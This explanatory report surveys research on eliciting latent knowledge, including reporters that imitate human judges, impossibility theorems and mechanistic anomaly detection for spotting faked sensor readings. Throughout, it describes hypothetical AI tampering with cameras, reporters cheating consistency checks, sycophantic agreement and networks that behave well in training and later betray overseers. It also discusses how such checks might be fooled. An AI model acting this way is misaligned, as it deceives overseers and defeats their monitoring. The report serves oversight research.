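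Honest answers are still possible when the predictor's concepts don't match human ones. Whether a town's residents are alive can follow from facts about atoms, even if the predictor has no variable for "alive". But the mismatch gives the translator more work, while the simulator's work depends mainly on how people think.

### Mistakes in the labels

So far the two reporters have scored equally because people labelled every case correctly. If people make systematic mistakes, the simulator can copy them and score better than the translator. For example, overseers might approve a long video despite one odd second that reveals a replayed recording. The translator would lose marks each time it reported such a replay.

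People do make mistakes of this kind. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined human judgments of whether an AI's response is faithful to a source text. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole response unfaithful. If one sentence in ten is unsupported, the lowest sentence score is 0 but the average is 0.9. Human labels tended to follow the average. Five language models scored each sentence in four test datasets. On two datasets, the average matched the human labels better than the lowest score did for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. A manual review confirmed that some responses labeled "faithful" contained real errors. An automatic checker would agree most with such labels by overlooking the same errors, though the paper did not test whether models trained on the labels learn to do this.

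Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage:

- Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident that some other answer is clearly better. Small quirks in how people phrase things would then give the simulator no advantage.
- Another AI could point out ways in which a label might be wrong. People could withdraw a label whenever they became unsure.
- Developers could find the few cases that do most to push the reporter towards imitating people, and then re-label those cases carefully or drop them.

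The amount of data matters too. If the reporter needs 10,000 labelled cases and people mislabel one case in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that every label is correct. With a billion cases, people would mislabel about 10,000 at that rate. ARC fears that a reporter for a very alien predictor might need a lot of data.

Even so, ARC treats label errors as the lesser problem. Without a method that favours the translator, it and a reporter that says what people would believe score equally well when the labels are perfect. A method that did favour the translator with perfect labels would also tolerate a few mistakes in them.

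### Penalising the wrong reporter

Training could break the tie by taking into account how a reporter works as well as what it answers. It would minimise the reporter's errors plus a penalty for some feature that the simulator should have and the translator should lack. If neither makes errors, training would favour the one with the smaller penalty.

Complexity is a natural feature to penalise, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator is more like a dictionary that says how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the length of that dictionary depends on how much the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. To use invented numbers, a model of human reasoning might take 1,000 pages, while the dictionary might take 50 pages for a predictor with concepts much like ours and 5,000 for one without them. In the second case, the penalty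 would select the simulator, even though that is when people most need a translation.

The Game of Life shows how this could happen. If the patterns behind the inhabitants' objects get larger, a full description of each pattern grows in proportion to its number of cells, while the description of how the objects behave grows more slowly. The simulator may also be able to reuse part of the predictor's model of people, since a predictor that forecasts what people will do already has to model how they judge what they see.

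Penalising computation time looks somewhat better. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning from the video, while the translator can look up the answer in what the predictor has already worked out. But in a network of 10 trillion variables, finding and combining the relevant ones may take longer than imitating a person. To keep the translator faster, the practice cases would have to require reasoning that is very slow for someone who only has the video and easy for someone who knows what happened. Codes are an obvious source of hard problems, but the predictor might be unable to decrypt a message too, which would leave the translator with no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of cases would work, and left the idea open for further research.

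They also considered penalizing the reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. The predictor may work out that a robber takes the diamond before it works out what the last minute of video will show. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator also needs the rest of the predicted video, because a clue might appear there.

The counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it knew either that the diamond was safe or that people would believe it was. This reporter would often work like a translator, but it would still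 answer "safe" when the robber went on to steal the diamond.

Entrants to the prize contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because the simulator has to give the same answers in two worlds that produce the same video. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could treat that internal state as a string of random numbers and use them to pick one of the stories a person would find consistent with the video. It might report theft in one world and safety in the other without using any information about where the diamond was in either.

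### Odd patterns across many answers

People might catch a simulator by comparing its answers across cases, even if each answer looks sensible alone. Detectives do something similar when they question two suspects separately. Each suspect can tell a convincing story, but it is hard to keep the stories consistent when neither knows what the other was asked. A reporter would likewise not know which of its answers people would compare, so honesty might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

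Christiano and colleagues describe one pattern that could reveal a simulator. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it. Over some range of plans, the vault actually stops the robber 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of these plans share a harmless-looking feature, *X*. For example, they may repeatedly read the same spot in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and help to take over the camera. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49% chance when a plan has *X*. People can see *X* but don't know what it does, so they still give tampering a 1% chance. Both give a real defence a 1% chance. For plans with *X*, the predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people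 give it about 2%.

The translator reports the predictor's probabilities, which are 49% for tampering and 1% for a real defence. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049, or 0.49%.

The simulator takes from the predictor only the forecast that the diamond will look safe 50% of the time. Whenever it does look safe, a person would think tampering and a real defence equally likely, because each had a 1% chance to begin with. The simulator therefore reports 0.5 × 50% = 25% for each. A person would rarely believe in both at once, since either is enough to explain the picture. Under the person's beliefs, both happen in 0.0001 ÷ 0.0199, or about 0.5%, of the cases where the diamond looks safe. That is about 0.25% of all cases with *X*. (ARC gives 0.5% for this last figure, which seems to leave out the final halving. The conclusion is the same.)

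| Reporter | Tampering | Real defence | Both together | Both together if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6.25% |

The simulator's answers almost never include both tampering and a real defence, although by chance about one in sixteen should. This pattern comes from combining the predictor's forecast of the video with a person's explanation of it, not from anything in the vault. Developers could run the reporter on many plans with *X*, count how often its answers include tampering, defence or both, and penalise it if the two appear together too rarely. A real vault might have the resources for only one of the two, so an honest reporter's answers could show the same pattern, though less strongly than the simulator's.

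A reporter can also learn to hide the suspicious pattern by starting with the simulator's answers, searching for features like *X*, and adjusting its answers until the pattern disappears. ARC notes that this cheat could look even more consistent than honest translation, because it can push the figures further in the direction the test rewards than honest translation does.

To cheat, the reporter has to find out where people's expectations about the video are wrong. Honesty would take less compute if this required running the enormous predictor many times, but a much smaller model might reveal most of people's errors. In ARC's example, the person's network has size *N*, an intermediate model has size 2*N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*. If compute is proportional to size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take about two billionths as much compute as one run of the predictor.

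Christiano and colleagues say their case against consistency checks is far from conclusive, and they think some check might still give honesty a large advantage. If they had to act with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. If each reporter had an independent 20% chance of being honest (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of ten was honest would be about 89%. But if all ten learned from people with the same blind spots, their failures would not be independent. The rule would also become useless if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms.

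### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Friedl and colleagues proved the tie between the two reporters as a theorem in June 2026. They use causal influence diagrams, in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In one example, an AI receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI can make a good guess about it. But the developers see only the same reports, so sunshine cannot directly affect the AI's reward. The example of the happy humans has the same structure. Whether the humans are alive affects the picture, and the picture affects the overseers' verdict, but the reward cannot depend directly on whether they are alive.

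The theorems rely on the difference between a truthful answer, which matches the world, and an honest one, which gives the AI's own best guess. An honest football referee can still be wrong, either from a lack of information or from a bad model of the world. A referee lacks information when following linesmen who are right 99 times in 100 but are mistaken this time. One with a bad model might wrongly believe that someone has bribed the linesmen, and so rule a goal offside when they correctly reported that it was onside.

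Theorem 4.1 concerns agents with neither problem. If an agent's observations are enough to settle the question, then above some level of capability its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. This holds in nearly all environments where the best decision depends on the state of the world and the agent's answer does not change that state. Developers can therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers when they can check the truth, but they cannot check everything.

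Theorem 5.1 is about evaluators who make "learnable" mistakes. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what the agent can observe, differs from its best guess about the truth. If raters misclick on a random 2% of yes-or-no questions, the most likely verdict is still the true one, so the agent has no reason to answer falsely. But if raters nearly always miss recordings replayed at dusk, the most likely verdict in those cases is wrong, and the agent must give that wrong answer to earn the highest possible reward. Friedl and colleagues conclude that every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that behaves optimally across the situations in question, will be an evaluation simulator. They use this term instead of "human simulator" because the evaluator may be a machine. Their proof covers only the questions on which the evaluator errs, and it does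 not show how an agent will answer in kinds of situation that training never included.

Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training and still finds no guarantee of honesty. The proof goes as follows:

1. Consider two goals. One is to say what is most probably true, and the other is to say what the evaluator will accept.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
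3. An agent that always pursues the evaluator's approval will therefore get the highest possible score in training.
4. If the training method may return any agent with the highest score, it may return this one.
5. In some situation outside training, the evaluator does make mistakes. There, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

The theorem rules out certainty when the feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour and training is indifferent between agents that are equally capable on the training cases. Indifference means that, for all the developers know, training might return either agent. The paper's abstract omits the indifference condition, but the proof needs it. The theorem doesn't give a probability of failure, and even a method that produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000 would lack the certainty it rules out.

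The result is close to ARC's informal argument of 2021, but it makes the conditions explicit, so one can see which of them a solution might avoid. ARC's penalties are meant to stop training from being indifferent. Ordinary training isn't completely indifferent either, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. The outcome therefore depends on whether honesty is the simpler function, which the theorem does not address.

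Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Developers could therefore still get a simulator even when translating between concepts is not a problem. Without shared variables, the AI's model of the world might contain nothing that matched the question, and it would then be unclear what an honest answer was. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from the AI's internals to future work, though it might let developers check why the AI gave an answer.

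### Describing a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tries to change which rule the model learns by attaching a description of the evaluator, including how good it is, to every training example. When people later use the model, they attach a description of an ideal evaluator instead. The researchers hope the model will learn to fit its answers to the evaluator described, and will then draw on knowledge that weaker evaluators never rewarded.

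Harris and colleagues tested this on political writing with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training texts came from four slanted points of view, two progressive and two conservative, and each carried a label naming its slant. In the test, the label asked for an unbiased view, which no training example had shown. On 1,350 new pairs of prompts, another AI judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with randomly shuffled labels. Before training on the slanted texts, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness. They treat the gains as a rough indication, because closely related models wrote the training texts and judged the results.

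Their other experiment is closer to ELK. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label based on *s* indicated how suggestible the judge was. Because *s* averaged 1, a model without labels earned as much on average by agreeing with a wrong user as by correcting one. With labels, it could earn more by correcting the user when *s* was below 1 and agreeing when *s* was above 1.

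In the test, the label described a judge with no suggestibility, which was lower than any level in training. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels. In six of nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before.

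This shows that a description can help a model generalize somewhat beyond the judges it trained with. But it is weak evidence about how a model would report hidden facts, because the reward in the arithmetic experiment always depended on whether the user was right. For about half of the labels, the reward was higher for telling the truth than for agreeing. The test extended a trend that training had already rewarded. In the vault, by contrast, no training case can reward a correct answer about tampering that nobody can detect.

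The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had objected to a similar proposal in 2022. Contest entrants suggested labelling each answer with the quality of the overseer who gave it, then asking for the answer of a far better overseer. ARC worried that the simplest way to do well in training is to model how the labelled data was produced. If such a model were given a label that this process could never have produced, it might treat the label as an accident and answer badly.

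Harris and colleagues discuss the same objection. They are unsure, but expect a model to treat the label at least partly as true information about its judge, because it has an incentive to learn about the judge in any way it can. They accept that no label will describe an evaluator perfectly, but think it is easier for people to describe accurately how they give feedback than to give feedback that accurately reflects what they want.

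For the town, the label might be "the judge knows everything that has happened to the residents". A model that applied this label literally would have to use the predictor's information, and could report that everyone was dead. But a model that had learned how real judges differ might treat the label as a description of the most careful human reviewers, who would still be looking at a perfect picture. A more informative experiment would hide some fact from every judge described in training, base the rewards only on what those judges could see, and then check whether the model reported the fact when given the label for an all-knowing judge.

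## Can one check that the humans look happy for the usual reason?

Overseers who only want to know whether a picture of happy humans is genuine may not need a reporter that answers questions. They could learn how the predictor produces such a picture when people really are safe, then check whether it produces a new picture in the same way. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether a model's output on a new input arises for the same internal reasons as on trusted inputs. It became the main focus of ARC's work on ELK during 2022.

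The idea goes back to the 2021 report. In a comment under the Alignment Research Center's post on the proposal, Christiano noted its similarity to the appendix on narrow elicitation, where overseers trace the history of a strawberry. ARC had first tried simpler remedies, such as penalties that might favour the direct translator, because they didn't require settling philosophical questions. By November 2022 it had "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the usual reason.

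### Explaining a good picture

The procedure starts with trusted cases, in which the overseers are confident that the cameras worked and nobody interfered with them. In most of these cases, people look well because they are well. The predictor's forecasts follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form recognisable people, views from different cameras are consistent, and the same people are there from one minute to the next. ARC asks why this particular network produces that pattern when given inputs of this kind.

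One explanation for why the predicted humans look happy is that training shaped the predictor to match reality, and in reality the humans look happy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this the teleological explanation. It is true but doesn't help here, because it would explain an accurate prediction of a faked picture equally well. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation, which derives the pattern in the predictions from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Such an explanation can ignore training, because the network would do the same thing wherever its weights had come from.

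The explanation will differ between predictors. A simple predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object that stays the same unless something happens to it. A more complex one might simulate light bouncing off atoms, so that the diamond's permanence follows from the physics. A program has to be able to compare the explanation with what the predictor does in a new case, but people don't have to be able to read it.

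Suppose the diamond normally looks the same in every frame because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that withstands small disturbances. If a robber swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, that explanation no longer holds, as with the swapped chair, even if the copy matches the original atom for atom. ARC suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could define that action as not stealing the diamond.

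This check looks for unusual reasons behind a forecast, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The first snowfall in a town makes every picture unusual, but the predictor may still forecast happy people for the usual reason, which is that living people will be standing in front of a working camera. Faked footage, on the other hand, can look just like yesterday's real footage. In ARC's notation, *f*(*x*) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly it forecasts that people will look well. For a new input *x*\*, the check estimates how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average of *f* comes from the same reasons that make *f* vary across the trusted cases.

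The same check might catch an AI that behaves well only during training. In an interview with Mark Xu, Filan (2023) presents the approach as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing in advance what it will look like.

### What counts as an explanation

ARC hopes to use heuristic arguments rather than proofs, because nobody expects to prove from a network's weights that people who are present now will still be present in a minute. Heuristic arguments reach an estimate by plausible steps and can be revised. Their main tool is the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

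Suppose people look well on each of two cameras in 90% of the trusted cases. If the cameras were unrelated, people would look well on both in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, but they actually do so in 90%. Both cameras film the same people, who are either well or not, and this explains the difference of nine percentage points. If the estimate were still wrong after accounting for this, there would be some further connection to look for.

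One can leave out part of such an explanation and see how much of the pattern the rest no longer explains. Without the connection between the cameras, the estimate falls back to 81%. ARC's check depends on doing this for a whole neural network, and ARC did not have an adequate definition of "explanation" when it proposed the check. It thought causal scrubbing, a technique from Redwood Research, might provide an alternative definition, but expected similar difficulties with it.

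### Allowing for hidden tampering

Even if nobody tampered with a camera in any trusted case, the predictor may have given tampering a small chance, and a complete explanation of its forecasts would include that chance. A check that accepted every part of the explanation would then accept tampering too. ARC deals with this by choosing a tolerance, ε:

1. Find an explanation π of why the predictor so often forecasts that people will look well in the trusted cases.
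2. Choose an ε larger than the share of this pattern that could be due to tampering or any other bad reason.
3. Call a selection of parts of π "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern. The set of truly good reasons must be one of these selections.
4. When the predictor forecasts a good picture in a new case, calculate how much of that forecast each plausibly good selection accounts for, and take the lowest figure.
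5. If some plausibly good selection fails to account for the forecast, treat the picture as suspect.

The overseers don't know which reasons are bad, so they use the least favourable selection. In the simplest case the reasons are separate and their shares add up. Here is an invented example with four reasons why people look well on camera:

| Reason for the good picture | Share in trusted cases | Flagged if ε = 0.001? | Flagged if ε = 0.0002? |
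|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody threatened the town | 0.90 | No | No |
| A common defence worked | 0.0994 | No | No |
| A rare but honest defence worked | 0.0005 | Yes | No |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.0001 | Yes | Yes |

If ε is 0.001, a selection may leave out up to 0.001 of the pattern. The two rare reasons, the honest defence and the tampering, add up to only 0.0006, so a plausibly good selection can omit both. It then accounts for none of a new picture that depends on either of them, and the check flags the honest defence along with the tampering. If ε is 0.0002, a selection must account for at least 0.9998 of the pattern. It can still omit the tampering but not the honest defence, because without that defence it would account for only 0.9995. The check then flags only the tampering.

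Any ε from 0.0001 to just under 0.0005 gives this better result, flagging the tampering and passing the honest defence, but the overseers would have to find that range without knowing which reason was tampering. The range exists only because tampering is rarer than the defence.

The check can also raise false alarms in ordinary cases. Suppose people look well for 10,000 good reasons, each with a share of about 0.0001. With ε at 0.0002, a selection can omit any one of them, so the check makes every ordinary picture suspect. ARC describes the same problem with a billion equally important reasons and thinks it is manageable. Developers could reduce ε by cleaning up the trusted cases, or ask the AI for plans that work for a more typical mixture of reasons.

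The method also needs limits on what a selection can leave out. If a selection could cover every case except the one under examination, it would account for nearly all of the trusted pattern and none of the new picture, whatever the picture was. ARC wants selection to be more like dropping a term from a sum than picking out individual cases. It has not worked out how to guarantee this for the tangled explanations a real network would need.

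### Why an unfamiliar defence looks suspicious

A defence that never appeared in the trusted cases fares worse than the rare defence in the table. Its share in those cases may be close to zero, so a plausibly good selection can omit it. The check may then treat humans kept safe by an unfamiliar defence the same way it treats humans whose safety is faked on camera.

In the example of the town with three plans, a check that flags both the faked feed and the unfamiliar defence would be no better than refusing every plan nobody understands.

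Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post, thought that this was the typical important case. People want AI to solve problems that nobody has solved, such as finding a safe cure for cancer, and there are no trusted examples of a new drug working "for the normal reason". Vaniver allowed that there might still be a normal reason for a patient to appear healthy, but doubted that this would help with something like a design for a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around a star that collects its energy), where no part of the result is familiar.

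Christiano agreed about the patient, but he was more confident that anomaly detection was the right thing to study than that ARC's repair would work. He also thought the simpler problem, with no new kinds of solution, was hard and useful enough to solve first. If the approach failed, he expected it to be because nobody could define what an explanation is, or because nobody could find explanations for the behaviour that matters.

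ARC gives two reasons why the unrepaired check might still be worth having. First, an AI could still do things that no human could follow, as long as the last part of the chain, from living people to the picture, stayed the same. Second, when the worry is that an AI will suddenly betray its overseers, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people look more closely. Neither reason helps much in the case of the town, where the overseers learn nothing by looking more closely.

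### Where the causes of two sensors meet

ARC's proposed fix uses a second, different sensor. With one camera, a chain of causes runs from the defence to living people to the picture, and nothing marks where in that chain the overseers' interest begins. A change early in the chain therefore looks much like a change at the end. With two different sensors, the chains share their early causes and then separate, and ARC proposes to look for the point where they split.

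ARC's example has a camera, and a pressure plate under the diamond. For the town, suppose the residents also wear wristbands that measure their pulse. In the trusted cases, people are well 90% of the time, and both sensors give good readings. In the other 10%, something has openly gone wrong and both give bad ones. If the sensors were unrelated, both would give good readings only 81% of the time, as with the two cameras. The extra nine points are the covariance of the two readings (a measure of how much they vary together), and they come from the variation in whether people are well: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

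The repaired check has to account for both this agreement and the readings themselves. It considers only selections of parts that account for nearly all of the agreement in the trusted cases and for each sensor's reading, taken separately, in the new case. Among these, it looks for the selection that accounts for the least of the agreement in the new case.

Suppose someone has faked both readings. A selection can include "tampering makes the camera look good" and "tampering makes the wristbands look good" but omit the link by which tampering makes the two agree. Omitting that link makes almost no difference in the trusted cases, where tampering hardly contributes to the agreement. The selection then explains each faked reading but not why they match, so the check flags the picture.

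Now suppose an unfamiliar defence has saved everyone. A selection must include "this defence keeps people well" to explain either sensor's reading. It must also include "whether people are well makes the sensors agree", because that link produces nearly all the agreement in the trusted cases. Together these two links explain the agreement in the new case, so every allowed selection explains it and the defence passes.

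This is the most promising part of the proposal for the two futures with happy humans on camera, because it would let overseers approve one and reject the other without defining "alive". But where the causes of the readings meet depends on the sensors. The causes of two cameras' readings meet at whatever is standing in front of the cameras, so lifelike automata might pass. With a camera and a pulse monitor, they meet further back in the chain of causes, closer to a living body, and a real system would need many such relationships. ARC thought the repair plausible for the simple explanations it could already write down, but set the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

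### Leaving out half of a plan

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, written in 2025 by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, describes a later proposal for the same difficulty, based on the idea that half-finished tampering tends to make sensors disagree. Deleting half the actions of an AI that fakes two cameras may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Deleting half the actions of an AI that honestly defends the vault may result in the diamond being lost, but both cameras will show that it is gone. So the overseers could use the predictor to test many incomplete versions of a plan and reject the plan if any version made the sensors disagree.

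Matolcsi thinks this is a clever idea that might sometimes be useful, but raises four doubts:

- ARC has no concrete method for it, and it is unclear why heuristic explanations would help.
- A plan has a huge number of possible subsets of actions. An efficient search might get round this, and it worries him least.
- The AI might hire people, or build another AI, to do the tampering. Deleting half of the hiring would probably give either a complete fake or no fake at all.
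- A robber might be attacking the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of an honest defence would then leave some cameras exposed, and the check would flag an AI that was doing its job.

This test would also miss Christiano's earlier example of a plan that cuts its own power if anyone changes a single action. ARC may therefore need to delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will fake the second camera", rather than physical actions. Matolcsi never understood how that would work. For example, an honest defence relies on gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether the predicted picture would still make sense if someone deleted that fact from its explanation.

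### Could one explanation fit both cases?

Ramana Kumar raised a more basic objection in the comments on ARC's post. An explanation of how the network produces its forecasts need not match the reason people have in mind, which is that the diamond looks the same because it is the same diamond. The network might contain circuits that behave like a belief in lasting objects in all the trusted cases but represent something else. In a new case, the diamond might be gone while those circuits operate as usual, so the mechanistic explanation would still fit even though the human one had failed.

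Christiano replied that it does no harm if some explanation fits both cases. The check uses the least favourable selection, so it needs only one selection that accounts for the trusted cases and not the new one. He was happy to suppose that the network's concepts were as strange as possible, but he could not see what would be happening in the world in Kumar's case to make the diamond look undisturbed, or which circuits would naturally handle both that event and an ordinary diamond. He tentatively thought that no such case exists, though he was eager to see one.

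Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, suggested a case that the check might miss. Suppose a network's reasoning covers whether to tell the truth or betray its overseers, and in every trusted case it concludes that it should tell the truth. Deceptive reasoning is then already part of the explanation, so a later lie might seem to have the usual cause. Christiano answered that one can replace the network's conclusion with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still explain everything in the trusted cases. This simpler explanation doesn't explain the lie, so the check flags it.

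Matolcsi was not convinced that the line between usual and unusual reasons can be drawn in the right place. A network that always does whatever gains it the most power would behave well at first and later betray people for the same reason. It may also have committed small acts of sabotage in the cases that were assumed to be trustworthy. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would let the betrayal pass, while a narrow one would cause constant false alarms.

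A similar problem arises when the AI in the vault is part of the explanation. People often explain events by someone's goals. For example, there is food in the shop because competent staff have the job of putting it there. Similarly, one could say the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI has the goal of making them show one, but this is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. An explanation of why humans look happy on camera must therefore go beyond the AI's goal, though it can hardly leave out goals altogether when the world is full of people and machines that have them.

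### Can the approach be shown to be wrong?

Kumar also argued that nobody could refute ARC's approach. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly forecasts that the diamond will look safe, "knows" that it has been stolen, and still makes the forecast for the usual reason. But if knowing about the theft just means that the forecast has an unusual explanation, the last two requirements contradict each other, and ARC would have solved the problem only by how it defined "knowing".

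Christiano replied that the approach could fail in many ways. Researchers might find no suitable definition of an explanation, no efficient way to find explanations, or no way to limit the selections so that ordinary cases pass. He said people could look for a network that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms although no heuristic argument separates them. He thought it would be better to avoid the word "know" and look for a plausible case in which training produces an AI that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from normal operation. If ARC did build the check, he added, anyone could test it on real networks.

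These replies show that the programme can fail, but most of the tests can't be run until someone defines what counts as an allowed explanation. Until then, if a critic describes a troublesome network, neither the critic nor ARC can show whether any allowed explanation treats the two cases differently. Kumar's complaint has more force now than in 2022, because Mike Winer admitted in 2026 that nobody at ARC had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture.

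Charlie Steiner asked whether the check merely moved the problem. If people need a second AI to tell them whether the first is reasoning in the usual way, they may need a third to tell them whether the second has been fooled. If they understand reasoning systems well enough to do without the third, they may not need the second either.

Christiano answered that there is no second AI. The check searches for an explanation and then for a selection that covers the trusted cases but not the new one. Both searches are problems in NP, so a simple program can quickly verify a proposed answer, just as a person can check a completed sudoku without being able to solve it. The overseers don't have to trust whatever found the answer.

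This is a good reply when the search raises an alarm, because anyone can confirm that the selection it found leaves the new picture unexplained. But the overseers approve a plan when the search finds no such selection, and then there may be nothing to verify except that the search found nothing. A weak search, or one run by an untrustworthy AI, could lead them to approve a fake.

### Can distinct mechanisms always be told apart?

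None of this works without a practical way to tell the two mechanisms apart. In the discussion of the 2022 post, Christiano conjectured that for any computation that can output 1 through two clearly distinct mechanisms, some efficient algorithm, possibly a randomized one, can always determine which mechanism was responsible in a given case. He knew of no counterexample and badly wanted to find one.

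In the easiest example, the computation outputs 1 if either *A* or *B* is true, so one only has to check *A* and *B*. A less obvious example uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. It can be zero because of where the zeros are, as with 0 and 5 above 0 and 7, or because two products cancel, as with 2 and 3 above 4 and 6 (2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0). One can tell these cases apart by replacing every non-zero entry with a random number. The first grid's determinant stays zero, while the second's almost certainly doesn't.

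The hardest example is the Fermat test, which every prime passes, but so do 561 and the other Carmichael numbers. A number *n* with no repeated prime factor passes for every base *a* exactly when *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it only because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16.

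Such coincidences are rare among numbers picked at random. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers. But a planner does not pick at random. If it looks for a multiple of 7 above 7 that passes the test for every *a*, it will never find a prime, and the first number it finds will be 1,729. One reader thought an AI with only the Fermat test lacked a capability that better training data would supply. Christiano's concern was this kind of search, in which an AI that can't tell fakes from real successes keeps trying actions until one looks good.

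A small change to the Fermat test shows that 561 is not prime. Calculating 2⁵⁶⁰ by repeated squaring involves calculating 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1. If *n* is prime, the only positive numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. Since 67 is neither, 561 cannot be prime.

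People knew the Fermat test for centuries before they found, in the 1970s, an efficient test that also rejects Carmichael numbers. The overseers need a way to find an algorithm that distinguishes living humans from a fake, because its mere existence wouldn't help them. They have to find it from the predictor and its explanation, without using much more compute than it took to train the predictor. ARC wanted a general procedure that would turn the Fermat test into a reliable one with only a small hint, but had no such procedure.

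As another example, suppose someone scrambles the program "*A* or *B*" so thoroughly that nobody can find *A* or *B* inside it. An algorithm that unscrambles the program and checks both would still tell the mechanisms apart, but finding that algorithm from the scrambled program could be extremely hard. Christiano therefore also proposed a stronger version of the conjecture, in which describing the distinguishing algorithm takes roughly no more information than describing the original computation.

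He put the chance that some precise version of the principle is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering at about 20%. The principle is a claim about all computations, with implications for number theory, physics and neural networks, so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence for it. Counterexamples are also hard to recognise without an exact definition of "distinct mechanisms". Even if the principle is false in general, it might still hold in some of the cases that matter. An AI that forecasts human faces presumably has a rich model of how people, light and cameras work, whereas primality is a bare fact about a number, and that richer structure might rule out anything like a Carmichael number.

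The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not settled the conjecture. The posts it has listed since 2025 are mostly about estimating what networks do. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* proposes some concrete mathematical conjectures about anomaly detection, so that proving or refuting one would at least count as progress.

### From anomalies to estimates

Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory until early 2025. By then, the group often assumed an easier version of the problem, in which developers have a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they don't. An anomaly is any case where the two would give different answers. This definition is unambiguous, but the check has to work without running the slow model, so it would have to find what the two models have in common internally.

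He was pessimistic even about this. For example, the fast model might be a strong chess network and the slow one a program that examines every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the network's activity to steps of that enormous search. He worried less about any particular obstacle than about nobody knowing what ARC's algorithms might look like.

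Matolcsi also doubted that ARC could decide what needs explaining. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. ARC therefore has to take some facts as given. But if those can include "the model behaves nicely when asked", the explanation is worthless for safety. Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from the computation and to take only facts about the outside data as given. ARC would prefer the simplest such facts, which counts against "this model always behaves nicely" because that is about as complicated as the model.

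The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had meanwhile chosen a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* explains that during 2025 the group set out to beat random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average behavior, means running it on many inputs and averaging the results. A mechanistic estimate works from the network's weights and does not depend on untested inputs resembling tested ones.

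Winer gives a mathematical example in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. They check 100 numbers and find that 58 do (both figures are invented for this report). Sampling gives an estimate of 58%. A mechanistic estimate might start with a reasoned guess of 50% and treat the numbers as unrelated. The results then change the estimate only for the 100 numbers checked, so the overall estimate hardly moves.

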